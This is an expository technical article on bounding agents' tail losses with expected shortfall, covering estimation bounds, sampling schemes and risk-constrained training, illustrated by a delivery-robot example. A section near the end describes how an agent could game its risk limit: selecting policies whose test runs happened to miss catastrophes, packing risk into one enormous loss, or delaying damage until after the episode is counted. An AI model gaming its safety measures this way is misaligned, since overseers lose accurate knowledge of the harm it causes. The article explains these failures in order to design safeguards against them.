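# Bounding the tail losses of autonomous agents whose actions change their loss distribution

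## Policies, losses and expected shortfall

Expected shortfall measures risk as the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Mathematicians in universities and banks developed it around 2000 for portfolios of shares, bonds and loans, where an ordinary average hides rare disasters. It can also be used to limit the losses of an autonomous agent, a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue an objective. The designer tells the agent to do as well as it can while keeping its expected shortfall below a fixed number. Unlike a small investor, who picks among risks the market has already set, an agent affects its own risks through its actions.

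### Agents, policies and loss distributions

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a starting state, and a cost for each step. It also has a transition rule, which specifies the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

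A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and the choice may be random. An episode is one run of the process from start to finish, and its total loss is written L. A larger L is worse, and a negative L is a gain. Researchers who train agents more often use the return, which is −L.

Take a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel across a town. It can go by a long route, where it always arrives late at a cost of 3, or by a short route through a crowded market. In the market it gets through cleanly with probability 95% and bumps into something with probability 5%. Four bumps in five damage only the parcel, at a cost of 10. The remaining one injures somebody, at a cost of 100. Multiplying along the paths gives the loss distribution of the policy "always take the short route":

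| Loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 5% × 80% = 4% |
| 100 | 5% × 20% = 1% |

The mean loss is 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.4. Under the policy "always take the long route", the loss is 3 with certainty. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin at the depot to choose its route, the loss is 0 with probability 47.5%, 3 with probability 50%, 10 with probability 2% and 100 with probability 0.5%. The town is the same in all three cases, so a figure for the robot's risk is meaningful only for a specified policy.

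Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, set up the investor's problem in much the same way. They write the loss as f(x, y), where x is the decision and y is a list of uncertain quantities, such as next month's returns. Each x then has its own loss distribution, which follows from the distribution of y. In their portfolio application, the distribution of y does not depend on x. An agent in a Markov decision process also fits this scheme if x is the policy and y is all the random draws that determine what would follow each possible action. The scheme fails if the policy changes the town itself, for example if pedestrians start avoiding the market once robots use it, because the distribution of y then depends on x.

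### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Before expected shortfall, the usual way to describe a bad outcome was value at risk. Fix a tail fraction ε, such as 5%. The value at risk is the smallest number v that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR = the smallest v with P(L > v) ≤ ε.

Many papers give a confidence level β = 1 − ε instead of ε, and Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices. On the short route the loss exceeds 0 with probability exactly 5%, so at ε = 5% the value at risk is 0, even though the policy injures somebody once in a hundred trips. It would still be 0 if the loss from an injury were a million instead of 100, because value at risk depends on how often the loss exceeds a threshold and not on how far it exceeds it.

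Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. The worst 5% of trips on the short route consists of the 4% that cost 10 and the 1% that cost 100, so

ES = (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 28.

If the loss from the injury were a million, the expected shortfall would be 200,008. Expected shortfall can also rank policies in the opposite order from mean loss and value at risk. The short route is better by mean loss (1.4 against 3) and value at risk (0 against 3), but far worse by expected shortfall (28 against 3). Suppose the designer sets a limit c = 20 on expected shortfall. This rules out always taking the short route but allows the coin toss, which has an expected shortfall of 15.5. Its worst 5% of trips consists of 0.5% of all trips at a loss of 100, 2% at 10 and 2.5% at 3.

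The phrase "average over the worst fraction" needs some care when single losses carry positive probability, as they do here. Set ε = 2%. The value at risk is now 10. Averaging all losses of 10 or more gives 28, but those losses make up 5% of trips and not 2%. Averaging only the losses strictly above 10 gives 100, and those make up 1%. The worst 2% consists of the 1% that cost 100 together with a quarter of the trips that cost 10, and its average is 55. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, gave a definition that does this splitting automatically. They work with profits; for losses, with v equal to the value at risk, it becomes

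ES = ( E[L · 1(L ≥ v)] + v · (ε − P(L ≥ v)) ) / ε.

Here E is the mean, and 1(L ≥ v) is 1 when the loss is at least v and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the contribution of any probability at v that lies outside the worst fraction ε. At ε = 2% the formula gives the correct value, (1.4 + 10 × (0.02 − 0.05)) / 0.02 = 55. Acerbi and Tasche also showed that expected shortfall is the average of the value at risk over all tail fractions from 0 to ε. On the short route, the value at risk is 100 for tail fractions below 1% and 10 for those from 1% to 5%. At ε = 5% the average is again (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 28.

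One consequence of that averaging is that expected shortfall varies continuously with ε, while value at risk can jump:

| Tail fraction ε | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 2% | 10 | 55 |
| 4.9% | 10 | 28.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 28 |
| 10% | 0 | 14 |

Raising the tail fraction from 4.9% to 5% lowers the value at risk from 10 to 0 but barely changes the expected shortfall. No reason for choosing 5% over 4.9% would justify such a large change in the value at risk.

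The same weakness appears when one estimates the two quantities from data. Suppose an engineer records n trips, sorts the losses, and reads off the one that marks the boundary of the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche cite a theorem showing that, in cases like the short route, this estimate keeps returning to both ends of the gap, here 0 and 10, however large n becomes. The average of the worst 5% of the sample does converge to the expected shortfall, with probability 1, but it can be far off when there is little data. A batch of 100 trips contains no injury about 37% of the time, and the five worst trips in a batch without an injury average at most 10, although the true expected shortfall is 28.

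The shape of the loss distribution determines how much the choice of measure matters. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that for normally distributed losses, with a binding requirement on the average return, the portfolio that minimises value at risk also minimises expected shortfall and variance. The robot's losses are far from normal. At ε = 5%, a normal distribution with the same mean of 1.4 and standard deviation of about 10.1 would have a value at risk of 18.0 and an expected shortfall of 22.2, but the true values are 0 and 28. At ε = 1%, the normal approximation gives an expected shortfall of 28.3, but the true value is 100. An agent that nearly always does well but occasionally does very badly has a similarly non-normal loss distribution.

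Rockafellar and Uryasev call expected shortfall conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and list mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as synonyms. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR, as defined by the next formula, equals expected shortfall. They avoided the word "conditional" because the quantity is not always the mean of L given an event that depends only on L, as the case of ε = 2% shows.

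### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing expected shortfall from its definition takes two steps: find the value at risk, then average beyond it. The first step is awkward for anyone who wants to optimise, because value at risk can have many local minima as a function of the decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round it. Write (L − t)+ for the part of the loss above a threshold t, which is L − t if the loss is larger than t and 0 otherwise. Then

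ES = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)+] / ε }.

As t increases, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(L > t)/ε, since only losses above t contribute to it. The expression in braces therefore falls while P(L > t) is above ε and rises once it is below ε, so the minimum is at the value at risk, where the probability passes through ε. If P(L > t) equals ε exactly at that point, the second term is E[L given L > t] − t. Adding t gives the mean loss beyond the threshold, which is the expected shortfall.

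On the short route with ε = 5%, any t between 0 and 10 leaves both the 10 and the 100 above the threshold, and the expression is

t + (0.04 × (10 − t) + 0.01 × (100 − t)) / 0.05 = t + (1.4 − 0.05t) / 0.05 = t + 28 − t = 28.

So every t from 0 to 10 gives the minimum. The value is higher outside that interval, for example 47 at t = −1, 60 at t = 50 and 100 at t = 100. This interval is the same gap that kept the sample estimate of value at risk from converging. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for losses whose distribution has no jumps and left the general case for later. Acerbi and Tasche's proof covers discrete losses like the robot's and shows that the minimising values of t always form the interval between the lower and upper quantiles. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their approach to distributions built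 from scenarios and finite samples.

Two features make the formula useful for agents. First, every t yields an upper bound, since expected shortfall is the lowest value of the expression. Anyone who finds a single t at which the expression is at most c has shown that the expected shortfall is at most c, even if that t is a poor guess at the value at risk. Second, the minimum over t combines with a minimum over decisions. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that finding the decision with the smallest expected shortfall amounts to minimising the expression over the decision and t together, and training algorithms for agents exploit this by adjusting a policy and a threshold side by side. With q sampled losses L₁, …, L_q in place of the full distribution, the expression becomes

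t + (1 / (qε)) × the sum of (L_k − t)+ over all q samples.

For a portfolio, whose loss is linear in the holdings, minimising this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. This reliability depends on the loss being convex in the decision, meaning that the loss from a blend of two decisions is never greater than the same blend of their losses. The loss is seldom convex in the parameters of a neural network. For an agent that uses one, the formula still holds, but a local minimum is no longer guaranteed to be the global one.

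### Likelihood ratios and the dual form

Expected shortfall can also be described in terms of changes of distribution, using likelihood ratios. Given two distributions P and Q, the likelihood ratio of an outcome is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities. The same definition applies to single actions. If one policy brakes with probability 10% in some state and another brakes with probability 30%, the likelihood ratio for braking under the second policy relative to the first is 3.

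A likelihood ratio is never negative, and its mean under P is 1 provided that Q gives no probability to outcomes that are impossible under P. If Q gives probability to such an outcome, that outcome has no finite ratio. For example, relative to the policy of always taking the short route, the coin-tossing robot has a ratio of 0.5 for the loss of 100. Its ratio for the loss of 3 is infinite because that loss never occurs on the short route.

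The dual form of expected shortfall is this:

ES = the largest mean of L under any distribution Q whose likelihood ratio to P is at most 1/ε everywhere.

At ε = 5% the cap is 20, so an opponent trying to maximize the robot's mean loss can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. The opponent raises the probability of the worst outcome, a loss of 100, from 1% to 20%, and then that of the next worst, a loss of 10, from 4% to 80%. This leaves no probability for the loss of 0, so the mean loss is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. At ε = 2% the cap is 50, so the opponent raises the probability of the loss of 100 to 50% and assigns the remaining 50% to the loss of 10, which gives a mean loss of 55.

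To prove this, let Q be any distribution within the cap and t any threshold. The mean of L under Q equals t plus the mean of L − t under Q, which is at most t plus the mean of (L − t)+ under Q. Since no outcome is more than 1/ε times as probable under Q as under P, this is at most t + E[(L − t)+]/ε, where E is the mean under P. The bound holds for every t, including the t at which the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression equals the expected shortfall (ES), so no permitted Q gives L a larger mean than ES. A weight used by Acerbi and Tasche gives a Q that reaches ES. The weight is 1 for losses above the value at risk, 0 for losses below it, and a fraction at the value at risk itself, chosen so that the average weight is ε. Dividing the weight by ε gives a likelihood ratio within the cap, and the mean of L under the resulting distribution is ES.

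If the robot's circumstances change by a likelihood ratio of at most 20, its mean loss after the change is at most 28, but its expected shortfall can be much larger. Under the opponent's distribution, an injury, which is a loss of 100, has probability 20%. The worst 5% of outcomes are therefore all injuries, and the new expected shortfall is 100.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure coherent if it has them all. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace the whole later theory of such measures to that paper. For losses, the properties are:

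- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger either.
- Translation: adding a certain cost a to the loss adds a to the risk.
- Scaling: multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk has all of these except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche give a counterexample with two bonds that never default together. Let each bond lose 100 with probability 4%, and set ε = 5%. Each bond alone has a value at risk of 0, since it defaults less than 5% of the time. The pair loses 100 with probability 8%, so its value at risk is 100, which exceeds the sum of 0 for the separate bonds. The expected shortfall of each bond is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80, and that of the pair is 100, which is less than the sum of 160.

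This matters in practice for machines made of parts. If a robot's arm and wheels fail with the same probabilities as the bonds, two teams that each test their own part against a value-at-risk limit of 0 will both find that it passes, but the assembled robot will do serious damage on 8% of its trips. Limits on expected shortfall, by contrast, can be added safely. If the arm's expected shortfall is at most 10 and the wheels' is at most 18, the expected shortfall of their combined loss is at most 28, however their failures depend on each other.

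Subadditivity follows from the dual form, in which a loss's expected shortfall is its largest mean under any distribution whose likelihood ratio is at most 1/ε. Among these distributions, let Q be the one that maximizes the mean of the sum of two losses. That mean equals the sum of the two losses' means under Q, and neither can exceed that loss's own expected shortfall. The same argument works for any other fixed set of distributions. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* describes coherent measures in this general form, as the maximum expected loss under several probability measures.

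*Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) disputes that a risk measure should be subadditive. It argues that bank mergers can create extra risk, and examines how a merger affects depositors, junior and senior creditors, and owners. The expected shortfall of a sum is still never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls, but this theorem assumes that combining two losses changes neither of them. If merging two banks, or putting a second robot in the same market, changes the losses themselves, the expected shortfalls calculated beforehand no longer apply, and their sum need not bound the expected shortfall of the combined loss.

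## What a limit on expected shortfall promises, and for which distribution

A limit c on expected shortfall also restricts how often very large losses can occur. If losses are never negative, then for every x above c

P(L ≥ x) ≤ εc / x.

To derive this, let p be the probability of a loss of at least x. If p were ε or more, every loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes would be at least x, and their average would exceed c. So p is less than ε, and the worst fraction ε contains every loss of at least x and some smaller losses, none below 0. Its average is therefore at least px/ε. That average is at most c, so p is at most εc/x.

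With ε = 5% and c = 30, a loss of 1,000 or more has probability at most 0.05 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.15%. This is the strongest bound the limit alone can guarantee, because a policy that loses 1,000 with probability 0.15% and nothing otherwise has an expected shortfall of exactly 30. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) uses the same kind of two-point distribution to show that Markov's inequality, P(L ≥ x) ≤ mean/x, is the best possible bound for someone who knows only the mean. A limit of 30 on the mean would allow a loss of 1,000 with probability 3%, which is twenty times as high.

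The bound requires that losses are never negative. An agent that gains 3,850 in 96% of episodes and loses 1,000 in the other 4% also has an expected shortfall of 30, because its worst 5% of episodes combines the 4% that lose with 1% that gain, and those gains offset most of the losses. To get the bound, a designer must leave such gains out of L.

### Repeated exposure

The 0.15% figure applies to a single episode. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the chance of at least one loss of 1,000 is 1 − 0.9985^1000, or about 78%. The limit also doesn't cap the largest loss, since it allows a loss of a million with probability 0.00015%. It doesn't cap the total either, since a policy that loses exactly 30 every episode meets the limit and loses 30,000 over 1,000 episodes. By subadditivity, the expected shortfall of the total over N episodes is at most Nc. For the policy that risks 1,000 with probability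 0.15%, the worst 5% of thousand-episode runs lose about 4,500 on average.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got few answers, but less safe after 1,000.

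A designer can start from an acceptable probability and calculate the limit from it. To guarantee that a loss of 1,000 has probability at most 1 in 100,000 with ε = 5%, c must be at most 0.2. This limit rules out even the delivery robot's long route, which has a loss of 3 every time and never injures anybody. Setting ε to 0.001% would allow a c just under 1,000, which the long route meets, but then only one episode in 100,000 falls in the tail.

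*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) describes the buffered probability of a threshold, which is the tail fraction at which expected shortfall equals the threshold. On the robot's short route, the buffered probability of 30 is 4.5%, while the ordinary probability of losing more than 30 is 1%. A limit of 30 on expected shortfall at ε = 5% is equivalent to a limit of 5% on the buffered probability of 30. This is stricter than a 5% limit on the ordinary probability, because the buffered probability also depends on how large the losses are.

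### Estimating the tail from episodes

Nobody knows an agent's loss distribution exactly, so engineers have to estimate its expected shortfall from test episodes. Only about εN of N episodes inform the estimate, which is 50 out of 1,000 at ε = 5% and 10 at ε = 1%. An event that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each episode and causes a loss of 100,000 adds about 2,000 to the expected shortfall at ε = 5%, but it would be absent from 37% of 1,000-episode tests.

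Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, proved an upper bound that holds for any number of independent episodes, provided that no loss can exceed a known maximum b. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, put it in a more readable form. Let δ be the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, for example 5%, and let η = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)). If η is smaller than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ

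ES ≤ (1 − η/ε) × (sample ES at tail fraction ε − η) + (η/ε) × b.

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample understates the probability of exceeding any given loss by at most η. In the worst case, the missing probability is η and all of it lies at the maximum loss b. The worst fraction ε of outcomes then consists of η at b and ε − η from the worst sampled losses, and the formula gives the average loss over both parts.

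The following table gives the bound for the short route, with ε = 5%, δ = 5% and a sample in which every loss appears in exactly its true proportion. The true expected shortfall is 28.

| Episodes | η | Bound if b = 100 | Bound if b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.87% | 97.7 | 794 |
| 10,000 | 1.22% | 50.0 | 270 |
| 100,000 | 0.39% | 35.0 | 105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 30.2 | 52 |

No trip has a loss above 100. If the designer knows this, certifying that the short route meets a limit of 30 takes about 1.2 million trips. If the designer can rule out only losses above 1,000, it takes about 147 million. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a sentence in the original paper that denied this dependence on b. The upper bound on expected shortfall doesn't depend on the smallest possible loss.

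The weight on b is η/ε, so halving the tail fraction ε doubles the weight, and the bound is just b until η falls below ε. At δ = 5%, that takes about 600 episodes for ε = 5% and 15,000 for ε = 1%. The margin in Brown's older bound (2007) grows only as 1/√ε. On 10,000 trips it would add about 20 to the sample estimate, compared with 22 for Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound, but Brown's proof requires a continuous loss distribution, and the robot's is not continuous. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound was the tighter of the two in most of their experiments. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) also calls their bound very sharp in practice, though suboptimal in its dependence on the tail fraction.

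All these bounds assume that somebody chose the policy before seeing the test episodes. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a procedure for approving AI agents for use in companies, therefore freezes the policy, loss function, tail fraction and limit before the test. It approves the agent only if an upper confidence bound on expected shortfall, not just the estimate, is within the limit. It offers the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded episodes, as one way to allow for sampling error. If 1,000 recorded episodes contain no catastrophe, the new samples contain none either, so the bootstrap can't account for catastrophes that didn't occur in the test.

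Extrapolation can go beyond the recorded failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a chat model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts would probably miss the failure, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would meet it about a hundred times. They examined a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which scores each test input by how close it came to causing a failure. The method fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to rarer inputs. The line is misleading if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

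### Losses without a known maximum

Often no credible maximum b exists. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, replace it with a weaker assumption, that the mean of |L|^p is below a known number for some p greater than 1 and at most 2. Their estimator discards the very largest samples, which would otherwise make it erratic. The chance that it errs by more than a is at most

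8 × exp(−k × N × (εa)^(p/(p−1))),

where k depends on the loss distribution. Halving the permitted error a requires 4 times as many episodes if p = 2, 8 times as many if p = 1.5, and 2,048 times as many if p = 1.1. Halving ε has the same effect. Since k depends on the distribution that the engineer is trying to learn about, the formula describes how the error shrinks but does not by itself certify an agent.

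Discarding large losses also biases the estimate downwards. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) shows that if the mean of |L|^p is at most B, dropping all losses above a level b lowers the expected shortfall by at most B / (ε × b^(p−1)), as long as b is above the value at risk. With p = 2 and B = 104, the mean squared loss on the short route, dropping losses above 1,000 lowers it by at most 2.1.

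Some loss distributions have an infinite mean. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(L > x) = (θ/x)^a for x above a smallest loss θ. The smaller the tail index a, the heavier the tail, and if a is 1 or less the mean is infinite. The expected shortfall is then infinite at every tail fraction, so no finite limit can hold. The sample estimate is always finite, though it doesn't converge as the sample grows, and an engineer who looked only at that number could believe that the agent had met the limit.

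Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect measured tail indices from many fields. Losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents have indices of about 0.6 to 0.7. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems, the estimates for eight lines of business range from 0.7 to 1.2, with six below 1. Chen and Wang accept that real losses are finite, since the world contains only so much money, but warn that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. For a Pareto distribution with index 0.65 and smallest loss 1, the expected shortfall at ε = 5% is about 7,000 if the maximum is a million and about 80,500 if it is a billion. The largest loss in 1,000 episodes is typically in the tens of thousands, so the data are little help in choosing between these maximums.

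### Choosing where to sample

Most complete episodes go well, so sampling them is an inefficient way to learn about the tail. Angell and colleagues instead sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model and reweighted them by the likelihood ratio between the two versions. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Evaluators who can restart an agent from any situation can instead choose where to sample to reduce the error in their estimate of expected shortfall. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers how to divide a fixed budget of N queries when evaluating a fixed policy. Each query samples what happens next after a chosen state and action. Each state-action pair has an influence σ, which measures how much one observation there typically moves the final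 estimate. A pair that receives a share w of the queries contributes about σ²/(wN) to the mean squared error, so the best shares are proportional to σ. For two pairs with influences 1 and 3, equal shares give an error of about 20/N, and shares of 1/4 and 3/4 reduce it to about 16/N.

The influences depend on the unknown loss distribution, so the method first runs a pilot that queries every pair equally, estimates the influences from it, and divides the remaining queries accordingly. How often the agent visits a state is a poor substitute for influence. Bourigault and colleagues construct a case in which the agent visits ten pairs equally often and their outcomes have the same mean and variance, but only one pair affects the estimate of the worst 10%. In that case, the best allocation has a tenth of the error of an equal one.

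In CliffWalking, a simulated grid in which an agent walks beside a cliff, their method had a mean squared error 41% lower than sampling by estimated visits and 76% lower than simulating complete episodes with the same amount of simulation. It also outperformed both alternatives in all 18 simulated inventory problems with supply disruptions.

The method did worse on language models that repeatedly review their own answers to exam questions. For two of six models, its error was 1.38 and 1.77 times that of equal sampling, because small pilots had missed rare but important outcomes and the method gave those situations too few queries. Averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on visits reduced the error to between 5.6% and 9.3% of equal sampling's error. On questions about financial reports, this averaged version did better than complete episodes for Phi-4-mini at larger budgets,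 but worse for Qwen3-4B.

The financial questions also illustrate a case in which the tail needs no special treatment. If the agent incurs any loss with probability below ε, the worst fraction ε contains every loss, and expected shortfall is the mean loss divided by ε. Sampling designed for the mean then works equally well, and on these questions it usually did better. The paper's guarantees hold only in the limit of large budgets and for a single fixed policy, so the method improves the estimate but does not replace a bound like Thomas and Learned-Miller's.

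### Four ways the agent's conduct changes the distribution

Every figure so far belongs to one loss distribution. Suppose the probability of an injury on the short route rises from 1% to 2%, and clean trips become rarer by the same amount. The mean loss goes from 1.4 to 0.04 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.4. The worst 5% of trips now contains 2% with injuries and 3% with damaged parcels, so

ES = (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46.

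A robot that met a limit of 30 with an expected shortfall of 28 now exceeds it with an expected shortfall of 46. The mean rose by 1 and the expected shortfall by 18, because dividing by ε magnifies any change in the tail. Pariente and Indelman's inequality also covers shifts of a known size, with the old distribution in place of the sample and η as the size of the shift. For η = 1% and b = 100 it gives 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 32.5 = 46, where 32.5 is the old expected shortfall at a tail fraction of 4%. This bound equals the robot's new expected shortfall, so no other shift of one percentage point could have raised it more, as long as losses stay at or below 100.

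The agent's conduct can bring about such a shift in four different ways, and they call for different safeguards.

The agent may adopt another policy while the environment stays the same. For example, the robot may start driving faster through the market and hit people more often. Old records remain useful because the market still responds to each action as before, but the losses in them come from the slower policy. Small differences add up over an episode. Pariente and Indelman prove that if one transition rule replaces another, the loss distributions differ by at most the sum of the expected differences at each step. A new policy changes the step-by-step probabilities in the same way, so a difference of 0.02% per step over 50 steps could produce the one-point shift above. A cap on likelihood ratios also limits the harm. If no outcome becomes more than twice as probable, the expected shortfall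 of a non-negative loss at most doubles.

The agent may also revise its plan midway. The robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its route has an expected shortfall of 15.5, against a limit of 20. If the coin picks the long route, the robot makes a new plan to toss again, because it prefers the short route's lower average loss. Calculated from that moment, the new plan also has an expected shortfall of 15.5 and meets the limit. But a robot that tosses again whenever the first toss picks the long route takes the short route 75% of the time. Its expected shortfall over whole episodes is 21.75, which breaks the limit even though each plan met it when the robot made it.

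In other cases the policy never changes and the environment responds to it. Pedestrians may learn that the robot always brakes for them, stop looking where they walk, and suffer twice as many injuries. More testing before deployment would not have revealed this, because every test involved pedestrians who were still careful. Researchers call such settings performative. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the distribution of their own inputs, such as a recommender whose choices alter its users' tastes or drive some users away. In the paper's simulated recommender, meta-learning, in which an outer process tunes how the system learns, improved performance partly by changing the users. The incentive to change them already existed, and the change of learning algorithm exposed it.

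Finally, the agent may optimise against the limit itself, looking for policies that have a low calculated expected shortfall whatever their real risk. Such a search can exploit sampling error. Suppose ten candidate policies each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per episode, and each goes through its own 1,000 test episodes. Each candidate has a 37% chance of showing no catastrophe, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 99%, and a search for the best test result will tend to pick that one. If the number of candidates K is fixed in advance, replacing δ by δ/K in the finite-sample bound makes it hold for all of them at once. If the agent keeps inventing new policies after seeing the results, a different kind of bound is necessary, and *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* derives one for rules learned from the same data used to test them.

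Even with a perfect estimate, the agent could put all its permitted risk into one enormous loss, since the bound εc/x allows a loss of any size x if its probability is small enough. It could also exploit the definition of L, for example by delaying damage until after the episode ends, when nobody counts it.

Training against a measure of tail risk can also improve safety if the designer blocks unsafe ways of improving the measure. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make the forecast of their worst failures more accurate. A model can do this by becoming riskier on ordinary inputs, so that its rare failures no longer stand out. To discourage that, they let an input's score influence training only where the change would lower that score. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game in which a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated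 grid with rare traps. In the password game, worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under training that minimised risk directly.

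## Training an agent under the limit with Lagrange multipliers and quantile estimates

A test needs a finished policy, and training has to produce one. Training starts from a poor policy and changes it after each batch of episodes, and the limit has to steer those changes. Let J be the policy's expected reward, a measure of how well the agent does its job. The problem is then to

maximise J subject to ES ≤ c.

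Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues devised training algorithms for this problem in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015). Earlier researchers had mostly put risk into the objective rather than a constraint, and Chow and colleagues name Borkar and Jain (2014) among the few exceptions. A constraint suits a designer who knows how much tail loss is acceptable but not how much reward a unit of tail loss is worth. Reward and loss can be separate quantities, such as distance covered and damage done. The delivery robot has only its loss, so J is its mean loss with the sign reversed.

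### The Lagrangian and its three updates

The usual way to train under a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The price is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression standing in for expected shortfall, the Lagrangian is

J − λ × ( t + E[(L − t)+] / ε − c ).

Training changes the policy and the threshold t to raise this quantity, and changes λ to lower it. If the policy's expected shortfall exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive whatever the value of t, because every t gives an upper bound on expected shortfall. λ then rises, which penalizes tail losses more heavily. If expected shortfall is below the limit and t is close enough to the value at risk, the bracket is negative and λ falls, but never below 0.

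For a fixed λ, the penalised loss is 1.4 + 28λ on the short route and 3 + 3λ on the long one. The short route is better when λ is below 1.6/25 = 0.064.

In each round, the algorithm of Chow and colleagues runs N episodes with the current policy and then makes the following changes, where a, b and d are step sizes:

- The threshold t moves by a × λ × (s/ε − 1), where s is the share of the batch with a loss of at least t. If ε is 5% and 10% of the losses reach t, then t rises by aλ.
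- The policy's parameters move by b × (gradient of J − (λ/ε) × gradient of E[(L − t)+]).
- The multiplier λ moves by d × (t + batch mean of (L − t)+ / ε − c), but never below 0.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises a quantity fastest. To estimate the gradient of E[(L − t)+], the algorithm finds the direction that would make each episode's actions more probable, multiplies it by the episode's excess loss (L − t)+, and averages over the batch. It doesn't need the transition probabilities, because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. With ε = 5% and t = 10, a trip with an injury has a weight of 20 × 90 × λ = 1,800λ, and a trip with a loss of 10 or less has a weight of zero.

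The step sizes shrink at different rates as training goes on. Suitable choices in round k are a = 1/k^0.6, b = 1/k^0.8 and d = 1/k. After 10,000 rounds, the threshold's step is about 40 times as large as the multiplier's. The threshold moves fast enough to settle near the current policy's value at risk before the policy has changed much, and the policy can settle at its best response to the current λ before λ has changed much. This separation lets Chow and colleagues analyse one update at a time, treating the slower quantities as frozen and the faster ones as settled.

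The policy provably converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal one. The proof assumes that episodes have a bounded length, that action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and that at least one policy keeps its expected shortfall strictly below the limit. "Locally optimal" means that no small change to the parameters would do better within the limit, though a very different policy might.

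### Losses before the multiplier catches up

Convergence describes the end of an infinite run of updates. It puts no bound on the losses along the way, and the robot's market illustrates how large these can be. Take a limit of 30. In the original market, the short route has an expected shortfall of 28, so the multiplier settles at 0 and the robot always takes the short route. Then the probability of an injury doubles from 1% to 2%, and the expected shortfall rises to 46. After the next batch, the multiplier moves from 0 to

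d × (46 − 30) = 16d.

If this happens after 10,000 rounds, d is 0.0001 and λ becomes 0.0016. The penalised loss is then 2.4 + 46 × 0.0016 = 2.47 on the short route and 3.005 on the long one, so the robot stays on the short route. It should switch once λ exceeds 0.6/43, or about 0.014, which takes nine batches. At 1,000 trips per batch, that is 9,000 trips and about 180 injuries, twice as many as in the old market. The update can't react sooner because its only input is observed losses.

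This calculation assumes that outcome frequencies in every batch match the true probabilities. With 100 trips per batch, 13% of batches would contain no injury even after the shift. For those batches, the measured expected shortfall would be at most 10, and the update would lower the multiplier or leave it at 0.

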